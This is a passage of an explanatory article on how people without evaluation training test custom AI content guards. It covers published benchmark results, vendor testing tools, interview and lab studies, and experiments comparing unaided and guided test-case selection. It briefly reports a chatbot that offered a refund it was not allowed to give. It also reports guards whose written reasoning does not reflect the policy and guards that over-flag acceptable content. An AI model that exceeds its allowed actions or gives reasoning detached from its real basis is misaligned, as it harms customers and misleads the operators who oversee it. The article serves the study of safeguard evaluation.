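# How non-experts test custom AI safeguards, and what their test sets miss

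## Custom safeguards, test sets and the scores computed from them

A custom safeguard, or guard, is an AI model or filter that decides whether a piece of content breaks a rule its owner wrote. The content can be a forum comment, a private message, a question to a chatbot or the chatbot's answer. The rule, usually called the policy, is written in ordinary prose. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives the example of a bank that may want its assistant to avoid investment advice. A gaming forum may want to find posts about cheating. Filters like these used to require thousands of labelled examples and an engineer to train a model on them, but many now require only a paragraph of text.

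The person who writes the policy, its author, usually tests the guard too, so the testers are often non-experts. "Non-expert" here means only that someone lacks training in evaluating classifiers (programs that sort items into categories). A clinician who bars dosing advice from a patients' forum may recognise such advice better than any engineer, and a teacher may know exactly what bullying in a class chat looks like. But they may not know how many examples to try, where to find them or how to interpret the resulting scores.

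### How a guard reaches a verdict

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the design in its simplest form. Gpt-oss-safeguard is a pair of downloadable models that OpenAI released on October 29, 2025. The safeguard's author writes a policy, and each time new content arrives, the software sends the model both the policy and the content. The model writes out intermediate reasoning and then a verdict on where the content falls under the policy. The operator can have the software block the content, pass it to a person or only log the verdict. To change the rule, the author edits the policy, and the model applies the new version to the next piece of content without retraining.

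The written reasoning appeals to non-experts because it looks like an explanation. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was supposed to interpret. Reasoning that sounds sensible is therefore weak evidence that the model based its verdict on the rule the non-expert wrote.

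The makers of a fixed-category classifier, by contrast, collect examples of safe and unsafe content, label them under their own policy and train a model to tell the two apart. The classifier learns a boundary from the examples rather than from the policy itself, so moving the boundary means retraining. The makers also choose the categories, typically ones such as violence, hate and sexual content. No standard list of harms includes unauthorised refunds, for example. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this limit with Air Canada, which had to honour a refund that its chatbot had offered by mistake.

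A guard is also separate from the chatbot's own safety training, which shapes what the chatbot will say according to the standards of the company that built it. OpenAI, for instance, trains its main reasoning models on its own safety policies, then runs separate classifiers around them as extra layers. A custom guard is the same kind of outer layer, but its author supplies the standard. It can also work where there is no chatbot, such as on a forum.

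### Four outcomes and three rates

To check a guard, the author needs a test set of examples, each paired with the answer the author considers right. An example is either a violation, meaning content the author intends the policy to catch, or acceptable. The guard either flags it or lets it through, so there are four possible outcomes.

Suppose a forum receives 50,000 comments a day, and 1% of them, or 500, are violations. The forum guard flags 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable comments. The author does not know these true rates, because finding them would mean applying the author's standard to every comment. The author has a test set of ten violations and ten acceptable comments. Here is one plausible result.

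| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Ten violations | 8 (caught) | 2 (missed) |
| Ten acceptable comments | 1 (false alarm) | 9 (correctly passed) |

Recall is the share of violations that the guard flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable content that the guard flags, here 1 of 10, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged content that is a violation. The guard flagged nine comments and eight were violations, so precision is 89%.

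Recall and the false-positive rate each use a single row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so it depends on how many violations the author put into the test. It is far lower on the live forum than in the test, because violations are rare there.

Published results often include two summary figures, accuracy and F1. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 17 of 20, or 85%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high, and here it is 84%.

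### How well models follow other people's policies

An author needs to do most of this because models often don't reliably apply the policies they receive. How badly the models do depends a great deal on the test.

OpenAI's own evaluation from October 2025 is among the strictest. Its staff gave each model several policies at once with each piece of content, and counted an answer as correct only if the label under every policy was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for an internal OpenAI tool. These scores are low largely because one wrong label makes the whole answer wrong. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score about 47%. A score below 50% therefore doesn't mean that a guard with a single policy is usually wrong,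 but errors on individual policies are common enough to add up quickly.

OpenAI also concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat a model that works from the written policy. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence for this. It describes a classifier trained on a single 14-category policy. In November 2026 the classifier beat dedicated guard models by more than 10 points of F1, including gpt-oss-safeguard, which was given the same policy in writing. Reflection built both the classifier and the test, so the result deserves somewhat less weight. A general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also came within 0.3 points of the classifier on users' requests while working only from the written policy, so relying on a written policy is evidently not a handicap in itself.

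DynaBench, which Hoover and colleagues published with their DynaGuard models, is closer to the situation of a business writing its own rules. It includes rules such as "Do not give discounts". The test set has 543 handcrafted dialogues, each with a policy of 1 to 91 rules (median 10), and the guard must decide whether the chatbot broke any of them. In 2025 the best DynaGuard model reached an F1 of 73.1% and GPT-4o-mini reached 70.1%. LlamaGuard3, a fixed-category classifier from Meta that nominally accepts custom categories, scored 13.1%.

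Newer models do better. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) tested two later general-purpose models on the same 543 dialogues and found accuracies of 83.1% for GPT-5.2 and 80.9% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. DynaGuard-8B, the best of the 2025 DynaGuard models, scored 80.1%. Since roughly half the dialogues contain a violation, a guard that never flagged anything would score about 51%. GPT-5.2 missed one violation in four (75% recall).

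The same experiment shows why one rate is not enough. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a fixed-category model, received each policy but applied only its built-in categories. Its precision was 100%, but it flagged only 2% of the violations.

Feng and colleagues built a second test, AdaptiveSafety, from 1,000 records, mostly of AI agents carrying out tasks with software tools, again with a policy attached to each. GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the violations, but its published precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 42% of the records that complied, compared with about 9% on DynaBench. An author who had read only the DynaBench result would have prepared for missed violations rather than false alarms.

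Dedicated guards also do best on test sets that resemble their training data. DynaGuard-8B fell from 80.1% accuracy on DynaBench to 64.1% on AdaptiveSafety. AdaGuard-8B, which Feng and colleagues trained on material like that in their own test, scored 89.5% on that test and 76.8% on DynaBench. This matters when a vendor quotes an average. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) report in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that NVIDIA's small guard averaged an F1 of 0.85 on two collections of custom policies, a respectable figure as of August 2026, but they still advise users to audit the model against their own policies and users.

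*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) tests how well models apply safety policies when the rules refer to each other. It uses 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policies have about 16 rules that stand alone. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in all. The hardest level keeps that structure but rewrites the policy in invented terminology, so that the model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety rules. The model must name the exact set of broken rules, usually five to seven, and any omission or extra rule counts as failure.

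| Exact set of broken rules found, June 2026 | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores are low, but the task is hard. A forum guard with one rule and a yes-or-no verdict has a much easier task. AI models wrote the conversations and policies and voted on the labels. Human experts reviewed only a random sample and agreed with the models over 90% of the time, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

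The last two rows of the table are the most useful to someone writing a policy. When Zhang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already sorted for it, its score at the middle level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. Much of the difficulty was evidently in combining rules, so a long policy full of "unless" and "except when" is riskier to give a guard than several short ones.

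Models made errors by matching keywords without checking who was speaking or whether the speaker agreed with the statement. GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that the chatbot endorsed a statement it had only quoted or denied. The equivalent error on a forum would be flagging a comment that repeats an insult in order to object to it. Such a comment is a near miss, meaning acceptable content that resembles a violation.

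Models can also misapply permissive rules. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, March 2026) gave more than 20 models the rules of four imaginary platforms and 2,000 pieces of text to judge under each. The esports chat allowed general insults and banned only a few specific kinds of abuse, while the shopping site banned all insults. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 on the shopping site and 0.51 in the esports chat. Dong and colleagues suspect that safety training leads models to react to offensive words even when the rules permit them. That is plausible, but part of the gap probably arises because general insults are the most common offence in the data, so a platform that bans them has more true violations for a model to flag correctly.

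All of these tests use constructed or selected material. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on ordinary traffic. The researchers labelled 4,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and gave models the platform's policy, which is about 3,000 words long. A quarter of the posts were drawn at random, and the annotators judged 2.7% of those to be violations. In September 2026 the best model on the random posts, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.55. GPT-5.6 had a recall of 0.58 and a precision of 0.31. Shieldstral, a guard that Mistral built specifically to take custom policies, flagged 34% of the random posts.

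The recall figures are based on fewer than 30 violating posts and could easily change by several points. The researchers, not Bluesky's moderators, annotated the posts. Bluesky's own moderation system did worse than most of the models, with a recall of 0.12.

Another quarter of the collection came from verified organisations such as news outlets and government bodies. With the full policy, neither Gemini 3.5 Flash nor GPT-5.6 flagged any of these posts. An author who tested GPT-5.6 only on these posts would have measured a false-positive rate of zero. But among the random posts, more than two-thirds of those GPT-5.6 flagged were acceptable, partly because violations were rare.

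The policy's wording also affects the scores. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed rules and exceptions to bare category definitions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. In SafePyramid, however, exceptions hurt performance. Detail probably helps when it clarifies a vague category and hurts when the model has to work out which rule overrides which. A policy author cannot tell from the text alone whether a given sentence will help or hurt.

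*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that steering a general-purpose model with a written prompt is "simply not robust enough". The paper calls for evaluation of how each prompt affects the model's judgments, for instance by changing the prompt and checking how the verdicts change. It also argues that such systems should only assist human decisions. Someone who writes a policy has reason to test it whether or not they accept that limit, because no published score covers their own policy applied to their own content.

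### What vendors ask authors to do first

The products that let people build guards include a place to test them. In F5's *Creating custom guardrails*, a training exercise for the company's security product, the user types a name and the one-sentence description "Detect any mention of financial forecasts or budget data". The user then enters one prompt in a test box. The prompt contains an internal forecast with revenue and expense figures and asks for a summary, and the product should block it. The user publishes the guard, switches it on and enters the same prompt again to confirm that the guard is active. For a keyword filter in the same exercise, the instruction is "Once satisfied it is working correctly, publish the guardrail".

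The F5 exercise's only test case is a blatant violation, so a guard that blocked every prompt would pass. Exercises have to be short, though, and this one doesn't represent F5's full advice on deployment.

Other vendors provide similar tools. Microsoft has a "Try in Playground" button, and AWS's *Test your guardrail* describes a test window that opens beside the guard in Amazon's Bedrock service. Edits to a draft do not reach the live application until the guard's author puts a new version into use. Bedrock also has a detect mode, which AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends for evaluation. In this mode, the guard reports what it would have caught but takes no action, so the author can watch it work without blocking any customers.

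NVIDIA's *Evaluation Methodology*, written for developers who use the company's guardrail software, goes much further and gives an actual test procedure. It tells developers to write down the policies, assemble a set of interactions with the expected behaviour for each, have a strong language model judge the results, and label the difficult cases by hand. It advises using real data from users or experts whenever possible, but also allows model-generated test cases. The procedure assumes a reader who is comfortable with configuration files.

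Even so, it reports its result as a single number, the compliance rate, which is the percentage of applicable interactions that comply with the policy. NVIDIA likens this rate to accuracy, and anyone who wants precision or recall must compute them with other tools. On the forum guard's test set of twenty, the rate would be 85%. A guard that missed three violations and raised no false alarms would also score 85%, as would one that caught every violation but flagged three acceptable comments. The first guard would leave abuse up on the forum, while the second would cause members to lose comments that broke no rule.

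## How people without evaluation training choose test cases

F5, AWS and Microsoft give guard authors a test window, and the authors decide what to type into it. Few researchers have directly studied how they choose. The closest evidence comes from professionals who build products on language models, students on a software course, and people who wrote rules for a filter or a chatbot while researchers watched. Most of them were not building guards, but like guard authors, they had a model that follows written instructions imperfectly and no ready-made examples to test it on.

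### Informal lists and gut feeling

Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners for an hour each. The practitioners were data scientists, engineers, product managers and AI researchers with two to eleven years' experience, and they worked on products such as banking chatbots and tools that summarise call-centre conversations. Their test sets were often just lists of examples in a shared document.

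The test cases teams listed depended on their product. Teams whose software turned questions into database queries sorted their examples into easy, medium and hard. Teams with customer-facing chatbots added irrelevant and nonsensical questions, because real users "try anything". Teams selling to large companies tested for harassment and sexual requests, and for whatever a particular client had forbidden, such as mentioning a competitor's products, which is effectively a custom policy. Some teams felt they lacked the expertise to write such tests and paid outside firms to do it.

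So the lists included more than obvious cases, but they covered only problems that someone had anticipated, and the practitioners kept running into others. Early releases worked like extended beta tests, in which colleagues and first users found these. The team would then add a line to the prompt, run a quick check and wait for the next problem.

That quick check was usually what Lee and Kahng call a "gut-check", in which people change the prompt, read a handful of outputs and decide whether they feel better. One participant described a larger version. Three developers spent an hour or two sending about 100 queries to the system and reading the logs. If the results looked good, they settled on the system prompt, which also held the team's guardrails. That is five times as many queries as in the forum guard's test set, but it is one person's account of one team and doesn't show what is typical.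 The method is weak because "looked good" is a judgement about the whole session. Unless somebody also writes down the right answer to each query, the team has nothing to score the next version of the prompt against.

The practitioners sometimes labeled a test set by hand and calculated proper metrics, mostly when they needed figures for a client or a manager. One said the people who reviewed outputs could do this about once a month.

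A larger interview study had similar findings. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people working on products that use language models, in fields from healthcare to law enforcement, for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026). Six were researchers, four designers, four software engineers, three data scientists and two marketing professionals. Twelve said they began with "vibe checks", meaning informal trials before any formal measurement. Only three could explain at all clearly what they did in a vibe check. A designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters and scored each reply out of ten in a giant spreadsheet, but said the scores were still based on vibes.

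Vibe checks were rarely the only evidence. Seventeen of the 19 collected feedback from users, 15 worked with subject experts and 13 had tried automated tests. But 13 also had trouble deciding how to evaluate their product at all. Van der Maden and colleagues list several such difficulties, including struggling to imagine what users would ask and testing only the "happy path", where everyone uses the product as the designer expected. They don't report how many people had each difficulty.

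For a guard, the happy path is blocking a plain violation and letting an ordinary comment through. One interviewee, who worked on filtering media content, gave an example far outside it. A list of banned phrases may work elsewhere but fail on a music catalogue that includes an artist called Child Abuse. Hardly anyone would think of a near miss like this without knowing the catalogue or looking through it.

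Van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks. They argue that language models are unpredictable and that qualities such as tone are hard to measure, so interpretive judgement is a necessary adaptation that researchers should support rather than replace. The argument is good for a writing assistant but weaker for a guard, because a guard returns a verdict. The guard's author can decide in advance whether a comment breaks the rule and then count how often the guard's verdict matches. The one interviewee who built a content-moderation classifier did roughly that, and reported F1 to colleagues because it gave them a single number.

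Lack of money or staff doesn't fully explain the habit either. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. It found that manual testing took up 76.6% of teams' effort and that only 36.3% of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms.

### What software students wrote about their testing

*Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) draws on 99 individual reports by students on a third-year university course. The students had worked in 21 teams and had developed and launched applications built around a language model, such as meal planners and film recommenders. ChatGPT picked out the passages about testing, and two researchers checked every passage.

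The most common approach was manual exploratory testing, which Magalhaes and colleagues use to mean trying varied inputs with a goal in mind, such as finding edge cases. Unplanned, undocumented trials came second. Fewer teams wrote test cases in advance, and some automated their tests of the surrounding code. Most teams mixed several approaches, and the paper ranks the approaches without giving a count for each.

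The top two categories seem hard to tell apart from the students' own descriptions. One report in the exploratory group says the team "mainly tried different prompts and analyzed the results". One in the unplanned group says the students altered their query many times until the results were consistent and correct. Both could describe the same process. The second team also stopped changing its instructions once the outputs in front of it looked right, a habit that matters for guards. Those outputs were bound to look right by the end because the team had used them to guide its changes.

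The course had taught these students exploratory, scripted and automated testing, but they had received no instruction in testing prompts. Testing counted towards their marks, which gave them some reason to present their work as orderly.

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is the early account of this behaviour in non-experts. Its participants designed prompts opportunistically and struggled to make systematic progress. They worked on chatbots, using models from early 2023 or before, but the description fits the students of 2025 well enough.

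### Thirty-seven people build a comment filter

Interviews and reports depend on what people remember and choose to mention, but *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) logged what people did. The study recruited 37 people with no programming experience at two American universities, all but about four of them undergraduates. Each participant imagined being a YouTube creator whose videos on gun control had gone viral, and first marked 100 real comments "keep" or "remove" according to personal preference. These labels were the answer key for everything the participant built afterwards.

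Each person then built three filters, in random order, with 15 minutes for each. In one system, participants labeled more comments, selected because their classification was least certain, and the labels were used to train a conventional classifier. Another let participants write keyword rules, such as removing any comment with both an insult and a political term. In the prompting system, participants described unwanted comments in ordinary language, and a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 applied the description. The prompting filters were custom guards, built by the kind of people such guards are now sold to.

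The rule and prompting systems showed how they classified a separate pool of comments, which let participants see mistakes and revise their filters. The software also saved each filter every 30 seconds, so Wang and colleagues could plot its scores over time. The table gives the final differences in percentage points.

| Prompting compared with | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
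| Keyword rules | +23.2 | −2.3 (not significant) | +10.5 | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Labelling examples | +20.5 | +7.4 (not significant) | +14.1 | −0.3 (not significant) |

Prompting had clearly higher recall than keyword rules, and therefore higher F1, but nearly the same accuracy because it also produced more false alarms. On average, participants had marked 35 of their 100 comments for removal. At that rate, a filter made by prompting caught about eight more unwanted comments per hundred than one made from keyword rules, but wrongly removed about eight more acceptable ones. Some participants would gladly have accepted those extra removals. One said that keeping unwanted content was far worse than losing an extra post, while another worried about ending up in an echo chamber.

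Prompted filters reached 95% of their peak F1 within five minutes on average, and 95% of their peak recall within seven. Precision rose a little in the first two minutes, fell, and then stayed flat. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how participants edited their filters: they tended to add new categories of unwanted content and rarely made an existing category more specific, which many found harder. The system removed any comment that matched at least one category, so adding a category could catch more violations but could not restore an acceptable comment that an earlier category had removed.

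When participants tried to refine a prompt, they often took a few misjudged comments and reworded the prompt until the model got those right. Some pasted the comments into the prompt as examples, and four people included more than five. One participant copied in an unwanted comment, but the model still let it through. Others replaced general descriptions with lists of words, hoping the model would catch spelling variants without generalising further.

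Participants had the most trouble with near misses. One could not get the model to distinguish a threat from a comment that merely used the word "shoot" or "kill". Another wanted to remove serious attacks on a person's character but keep mild ones, such as calling someone a fool. A third never worked out why the filter had removed "Jessica is the best".

People also reviewed far fewer comments when they wrote prompts, 53 on average, compared with 133 when they used the labelling system and 127 when they wrote keyword rules. Reading less abuse is a benefit for someone building a filter to avoid it. But it also means that people saw the fewest of their filter's mistakes when they wrote prompts, which produced the broadest filters.

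The choice of comments made the task easier than it would be on a live forum. Wang and colleagues collected more than 5,000 comments and used an automatic toxicity score to select 800, nearly half of them toxic. Participants wanted to remove roughly one comment in three, so anyone who scrolled for a minute would find something the filter had missed. On the forum in the running example, only one comment in a hundred is a violation, so someone reading at random would see far fewer comments that might suggest a new category. Even in the selected set, one participant who wanted to remove calls for violence complained of finding none to label.

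The researchers supplied the comments, so the experiment shows how people revise a filter but not which test cases they would have made up. The answer key may also have become outdated during the session. Participants kept reading comments after labelling their 100, and looking at examples can change what a person wants removed, an effect known as criteria drift. A current model would probably apply the same prompts better, but it is less clear that a better model would make people more willing to narrow a category.

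### Clinicians and lawyers working from scenarios

Unlike students judging YouTube comments, the nine participants in the first part of *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) had specialist knowledge of their subject. They were clinical mental health experts, eight of them with doctorates, who met in online workshops between January and April 2024 to help OpenAI design rules for how a chatbot should answer questions about mental health. The researchers observed 19 of these workshops. The rules governed the chatbot's own replies rather than a separate guard, but turning professional judgement into written policy is much the same task.

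The experts worked from example exchanges between a user and a chatbot. They sorted these scenarios into categories, argued over the labels and drafted rules. Their discussion became richer once they had concrete cases to read. After reading a message about dark thoughts, one expert said the model should ask how severe the thoughts were and how long they had lasted. Another added that it might ask the user to rate their safety from zero to ten. A third expert made a rule against a mistake only after it had turned up several times.

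The experts therefore used the scenarios to come up with rules but not to test them, because they had no model that followed their draft. One expert pointed out that a sensible-looking rule could have unforeseen consequences, and that it would help to see how the rules worked in practice. All of them had internet access and could have tried their ideas on a public chatbot, but the researchers saw nobody do so. The researchers suggest that the experts were busy with the workshop tasks or didn't know how to give a chatbot custom instructions.

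Feng, Kuo and colleagues then built PolicyPad, a shared editor that includes a model applying the current draft. They tested it with 22 experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law, who worked in groups of two to four. Five of the experts had taken part in the earlier workshops. Each group spent 25 minutes drafting in PolicyPad and 25 in a plainer editor. Both editors included the model, but only PolicyPad put scenarios inside the document, where the group could open them, rerun them and edit the replies together.

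The experts tested readily when they had a model to try. They noticed, for example, that it gave opinions on whether a risk was worth taking. They could write a rule against this, regenerate the reply and see what changed. At the end of one session, a legal expert was pleased to see the model doing everything the group had discussed. This kind of check is useful for confirming that a new rule has taken effect. But it used the same conversations that had suggested the rules, so it was a poor guide to how the model would behave in conversations the group had not read.

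About 52% of the statements that groups wrote in PolicyPad contained something absent from a set of existing policies, compared with 18% in the plainer editor. Experts from other groups gave the policies from the two editors similar ratings for importance and agreement. Better access to examples seems to have helped people think of a wider range of things to write down. The study did not measure whether it made the model behave better.

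Feng, Kuo and colleagues also chose the examples, preparing ten scenarios in each field and giving each group five per task. The topics came from collections of realistic questions, but one researcher wrote the follow-up messages in the longer conversations. The researchers accept that different scenarios could have led the groups to different rules, and that their set may leave out situations the experts meet at work. Groups could write their own scenarios, and the researchers suggest giving future groups time to do so before starting on the policy.

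### Do people test only what they expect the guard to catch?

F5's training exercise tests its guard on one blatant violation. It feels natural to choose a case that should trigger the rule. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this the positive test strategy, in which people check a hypothesis on cases they expect to have the property in question. Someone who writes a guard assumes that it flags everything that breaks the rule and nothing else, so a positive test is a violation and a negative test is an acceptable comment.

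The classic demonstration is an experiment the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. As Klayman and Ha describe it, Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each proposal, they heard only whether it fitted. People quickly formed an idea such as "increasing by 2" and tried sets like 6, 8, 10. These all fitted, and people often became quite confident. But the rule was any three increasing numbers. A set like 2, 4, 7 would have exposed the error, but sets that go up by 2 never could, because they fit both rules.

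An author who tests only violations won't notice that a guard flags too much. Suppose the policy bans threats, and the guard removes any comment containing the word "kill". It will correctly flag every threat the author types with that word in it. The author will discover the fault only by trying something like "that joke killed me" or, more likely, when a member complains. If the guard instead catches open threats but misses veiled ones, the author has to test violations to find the fault. Most real guards make both kinds of error, so testing either violations or acceptable comments can reveal a fault.

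Klayman and Ha use this dependence on circumstances to defend the strategy. They distinguish it from confirmation bias in the sense of avoiding evidence that one is wrong, because a positive test can prove the tester wrong. For example, an author who enters a violation and sees the guard let it through has learned that the guard misses that case. Klayman and Ha argue that the strategy can be "a very good heuristic" under realistic conditions, and that Wason deliberately built a task in which it fails.

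The forum guard illustrates their point. It misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable comments, so an author with a few minutes to spare and no other information would find a fault sooner by testing random violations than random acceptable comments. This holds only if the violations are typical of those on the forum, because the guard is much less likely to miss a blatant one made up for the test. An author who picks acceptable comments that closely resemble violations, instead of random ones, can also expect more than 5% of them to be wrongly flagged.

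None of these researchers measured the positive test strategy in people building guards. That would require counting the violations and acceptable examples each person chose to try, and no such count appears in the interviews, the student reports, the filter experiment or the workshops. The evidence they do offer is mixed. The participants who kept adding categories behaved as if they were looking for missed violations, but they were reading comments that the software showed them, and effort explains their behaviour at least as well. The practitioners who listed off-topic and nonsensical questions were clearly testing beyond the cases they wanted to block.

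An author working alone with a test box will probably still use positive tests. Klayman and Ha conclude that people fall back on these tests when they lack specific information or when the task is demanding. A policy also describes violations, so violations come to mind most easily. People test more widely when they have enough attempts and no pressure to answer quickly.

Klayman and Ha also report a variation on Wason's task in which the experimenters sorted each set of numbers into one of two named classes, DAX and MED, instead of saying "yes" or "no". Participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated each class as having its own rule and ran positive tests on both, and many more of them found the answer. If that carries over from number puzzles to moderation, an author who writes down what the forum allows as well as what it bans, which nobody in these studies tried,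 would have a second description to test.

### Who took part, and for how long

No group in these studies closely resembles a forum owner or a clinician setting up a guard alone. Lee and Kahng, and van der Maden and colleagues, interviewed professionals working on products, and the students who wrote the 99 reports had taken lessons in software testing. Informal trials were common even in both groups, so someone without that background seems unlikely to be more systematic. The mental health and legal experts lacked such training, but they worked in groups with a facilitator and supplied scenarios.

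Wang and colleagues' participants come closest, but they had no channel or audience and only 15 minutes for each filter. People who own a filter have stronger reasons to get it right and can keep adjusting it for months. Wang and colleagues expect ordinary users to notice mistakes as they browse and to make small changes over many short sessions. A single lab visit of about two hours can't reproduce that. The plateau after five minutes may partly reflect that nothing further depended on the result.

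The samples are also small, and the filter experiment covered only English comments on American politics. The finding that 12 of 19 practitioners began with vibe checks can't be used to estimate how many guard authors do. There is better evidence that people tend to fix the mistakes they happen to see, because this appears in interviews, students' reports and logged behaviour. There is much less evidence on how authors fill an empty test box when no researcher supplies the comments. Lee and Kahng followed their interviews with a controlled experiment that bears on this more directly.

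## Unaided and guided test selection in controlled experiments

In unaided selection, people choose their own test cases, either by writing whatever comes to mind or by checking whichever comments they notice in a list of real ones. In guided selection, software proposes the cases and the person judges them. In two controlled experiments, each participant used both methods, with about ten minutes for each. Participants in both experiments found far more of the model's mistakes with guidance.

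### Writing a moderation policy with and without suggested cases

Lee and Kahng recruited 16 people through university mailing lists in South Korea. All of them used generative AI often and had taken a course in AI or machine learning, or had equivalent experience, so they probably knew more about test sets than most guard authors do. Each participant played the designer of two new online platforms, a campus forum and a restaurant review site, and for each one wrote instructions telling a model which comments to filter out. The policy had to allow criticism but block personal attacks, slurs and serious unverified allegations, and participants could add their own judgement about what to allow.

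Each person used a plain editor for one site and a guided tool for the other, and the order varied between participants. They had up to ten minutes with each, and both started with the same three test examples. In the plain editor, people typed comments, looked at the model's verdicts and edited the instructions.

The guided tool added a loop, which Lee and Kahng illustrate with a bank's chatbot that should answer only financial questions. A language model reads the current instructions and generates inputs that those instructions may not handle well, such as a customer asking how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs. The chatbot refuses because it treats this as an employment question. The user marks the refusal as incorrect and gives a reason, either picking one of two that the tool suggests or writing a new one. The reason might be that credit score questions deserve an answer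 even when they come up alongside a job search.

The tool then generates three similar inputs to check whether the reason holds beyond the original case, and the user labels those too. Next it proposes a new line for the instructions, which the user can accept, edit or reject. Finally, it reruns every example collected so far and shows the old and new answers side by side. Another model provisionally marks each new answer right or wrong, and the user can overrule it.

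| Lee and Kahng's 16 participants | Unaided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of examples in the test set | 7.94 | 14.19 |
| Examples that exposed a failure | 23 of 86 (26.7%) | 93 of 179 (51.9%) |
| Average coverage of 24 content categories | 49% | 58% |
| Average F1 on 20 held-out comments | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The average test set sizes seem to include the three supplied examples, because 86 and 179 examples come to about five and eleven per person. So people working unaided thought of roughly five test cases in ten minutes.

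An example counted as exposing a failure if the participant marked the model's answer as wrong at least once. The guided tool's high share of these examples is partly due to its design. Whenever someone explained a failure, the tool could add three similar examples to the test set, and a model that gets the original wrong will often get those wrong too. The 93 failures therefore probably represent far fewer separate faults. People using the guided tool had nearly twice as many examples but covered only about two more categories on average (13.8 against 11.7), which also suggests overlap. The categories describe things like a comment's target, severity and style. One participant also complained that the generated examples looked alike.

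The held-out comments give the most useful comparison, because neither the participants nor the tool chose them. Lee and Kahng took 20 real comments from each kind of site, of which eight were borderline, nine were clearly acceptable and three were clear violations. Participants labelled them after finishing each task, and the researchers then ran each person's final instructions on them. Instructions written with the guided tool matched their author's labels significantly better than those written unaided (p = 0.024). In the unaided condition, four of the 16 people finished with instructions that changed no verdicts on these comments, while everyone using the guided tool changed at least one.

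The guided tool also suggested reasons and wrote revisions, so better test cases may not explain the whole gain. The final instructions averaged 111 words with the tool and 81 without it. Nine of the 16 guided sets of instructions included concrete examples, compared with two of the unaided ones. A model may have drafted much of that extra text. No group received the generated cases without help with wording, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The generated cases could also have changed participants' views on what to remove before they labelled the held-out comments.

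### Simulated authors with fixed rules

Lee and Kahng also tested the tool on simulated authors. For each site they wrote four sets of fixed rules, each representing one author. One simulated author rejected all profanity and insults, for example, while another tolerated harsh language but not extreme hate speech or threats. The rules determined the right answer for every comment, so the researchers could count failures without asking people to judge the comments. But a language model had to sort the comments into the categories that the rules used, and it was right 89% of the time.

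They then compared three ways of getting a model to write test comments. When they asked for typical comments, only 3.1% exposed a failure, so an author would have to try about 32 comments to expect one failure. When they asked for comments that would make the moderating model fail, 49.7% did, and with the guided tool's own method, 63.5% did.

The starting instructions in these simulations gave the right verdict on only about 40% of the held-out real comments, though that set was deliberately difficult and they would have done better on ordinary traffic. An author who tested them on typical model-written comments would probably have thought them nearly perfect. When Lee and Kahng's human participants worked unaided, about a quarter of their examples exposed a failure, which is a higher rate than for the model-written comments. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, though, because the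 participants had their own standards and their own versions of the instructions.

The researchers also measured the share of generated comments that at least one of the four simulated authors would regard as a failure. It was 91.7% for the guided tool and 67.7% for the comments written to make the model fail. The tool was evidently good at finding cases on which reasonable policies differ, which are the cases an author most needs to decide.

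Finding failures was easier than fixing them. One round of the full loop raised accuracy on the held-out comments from 40.3% to 50.2%. A simpler version, which skipped the reasons and the similar cases, reached only 42.8%. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from working out why a case failed rather than just patching it. In a longer simulation, accuracy rose from 41% to 52% in the first round and then slowly to 59% by the eighth. Even with an author who never changed their mind, the instructions still led to the wrong verdict on about four in ten of the held-out comments after eight rounds.

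### Choosing among messages that already exist

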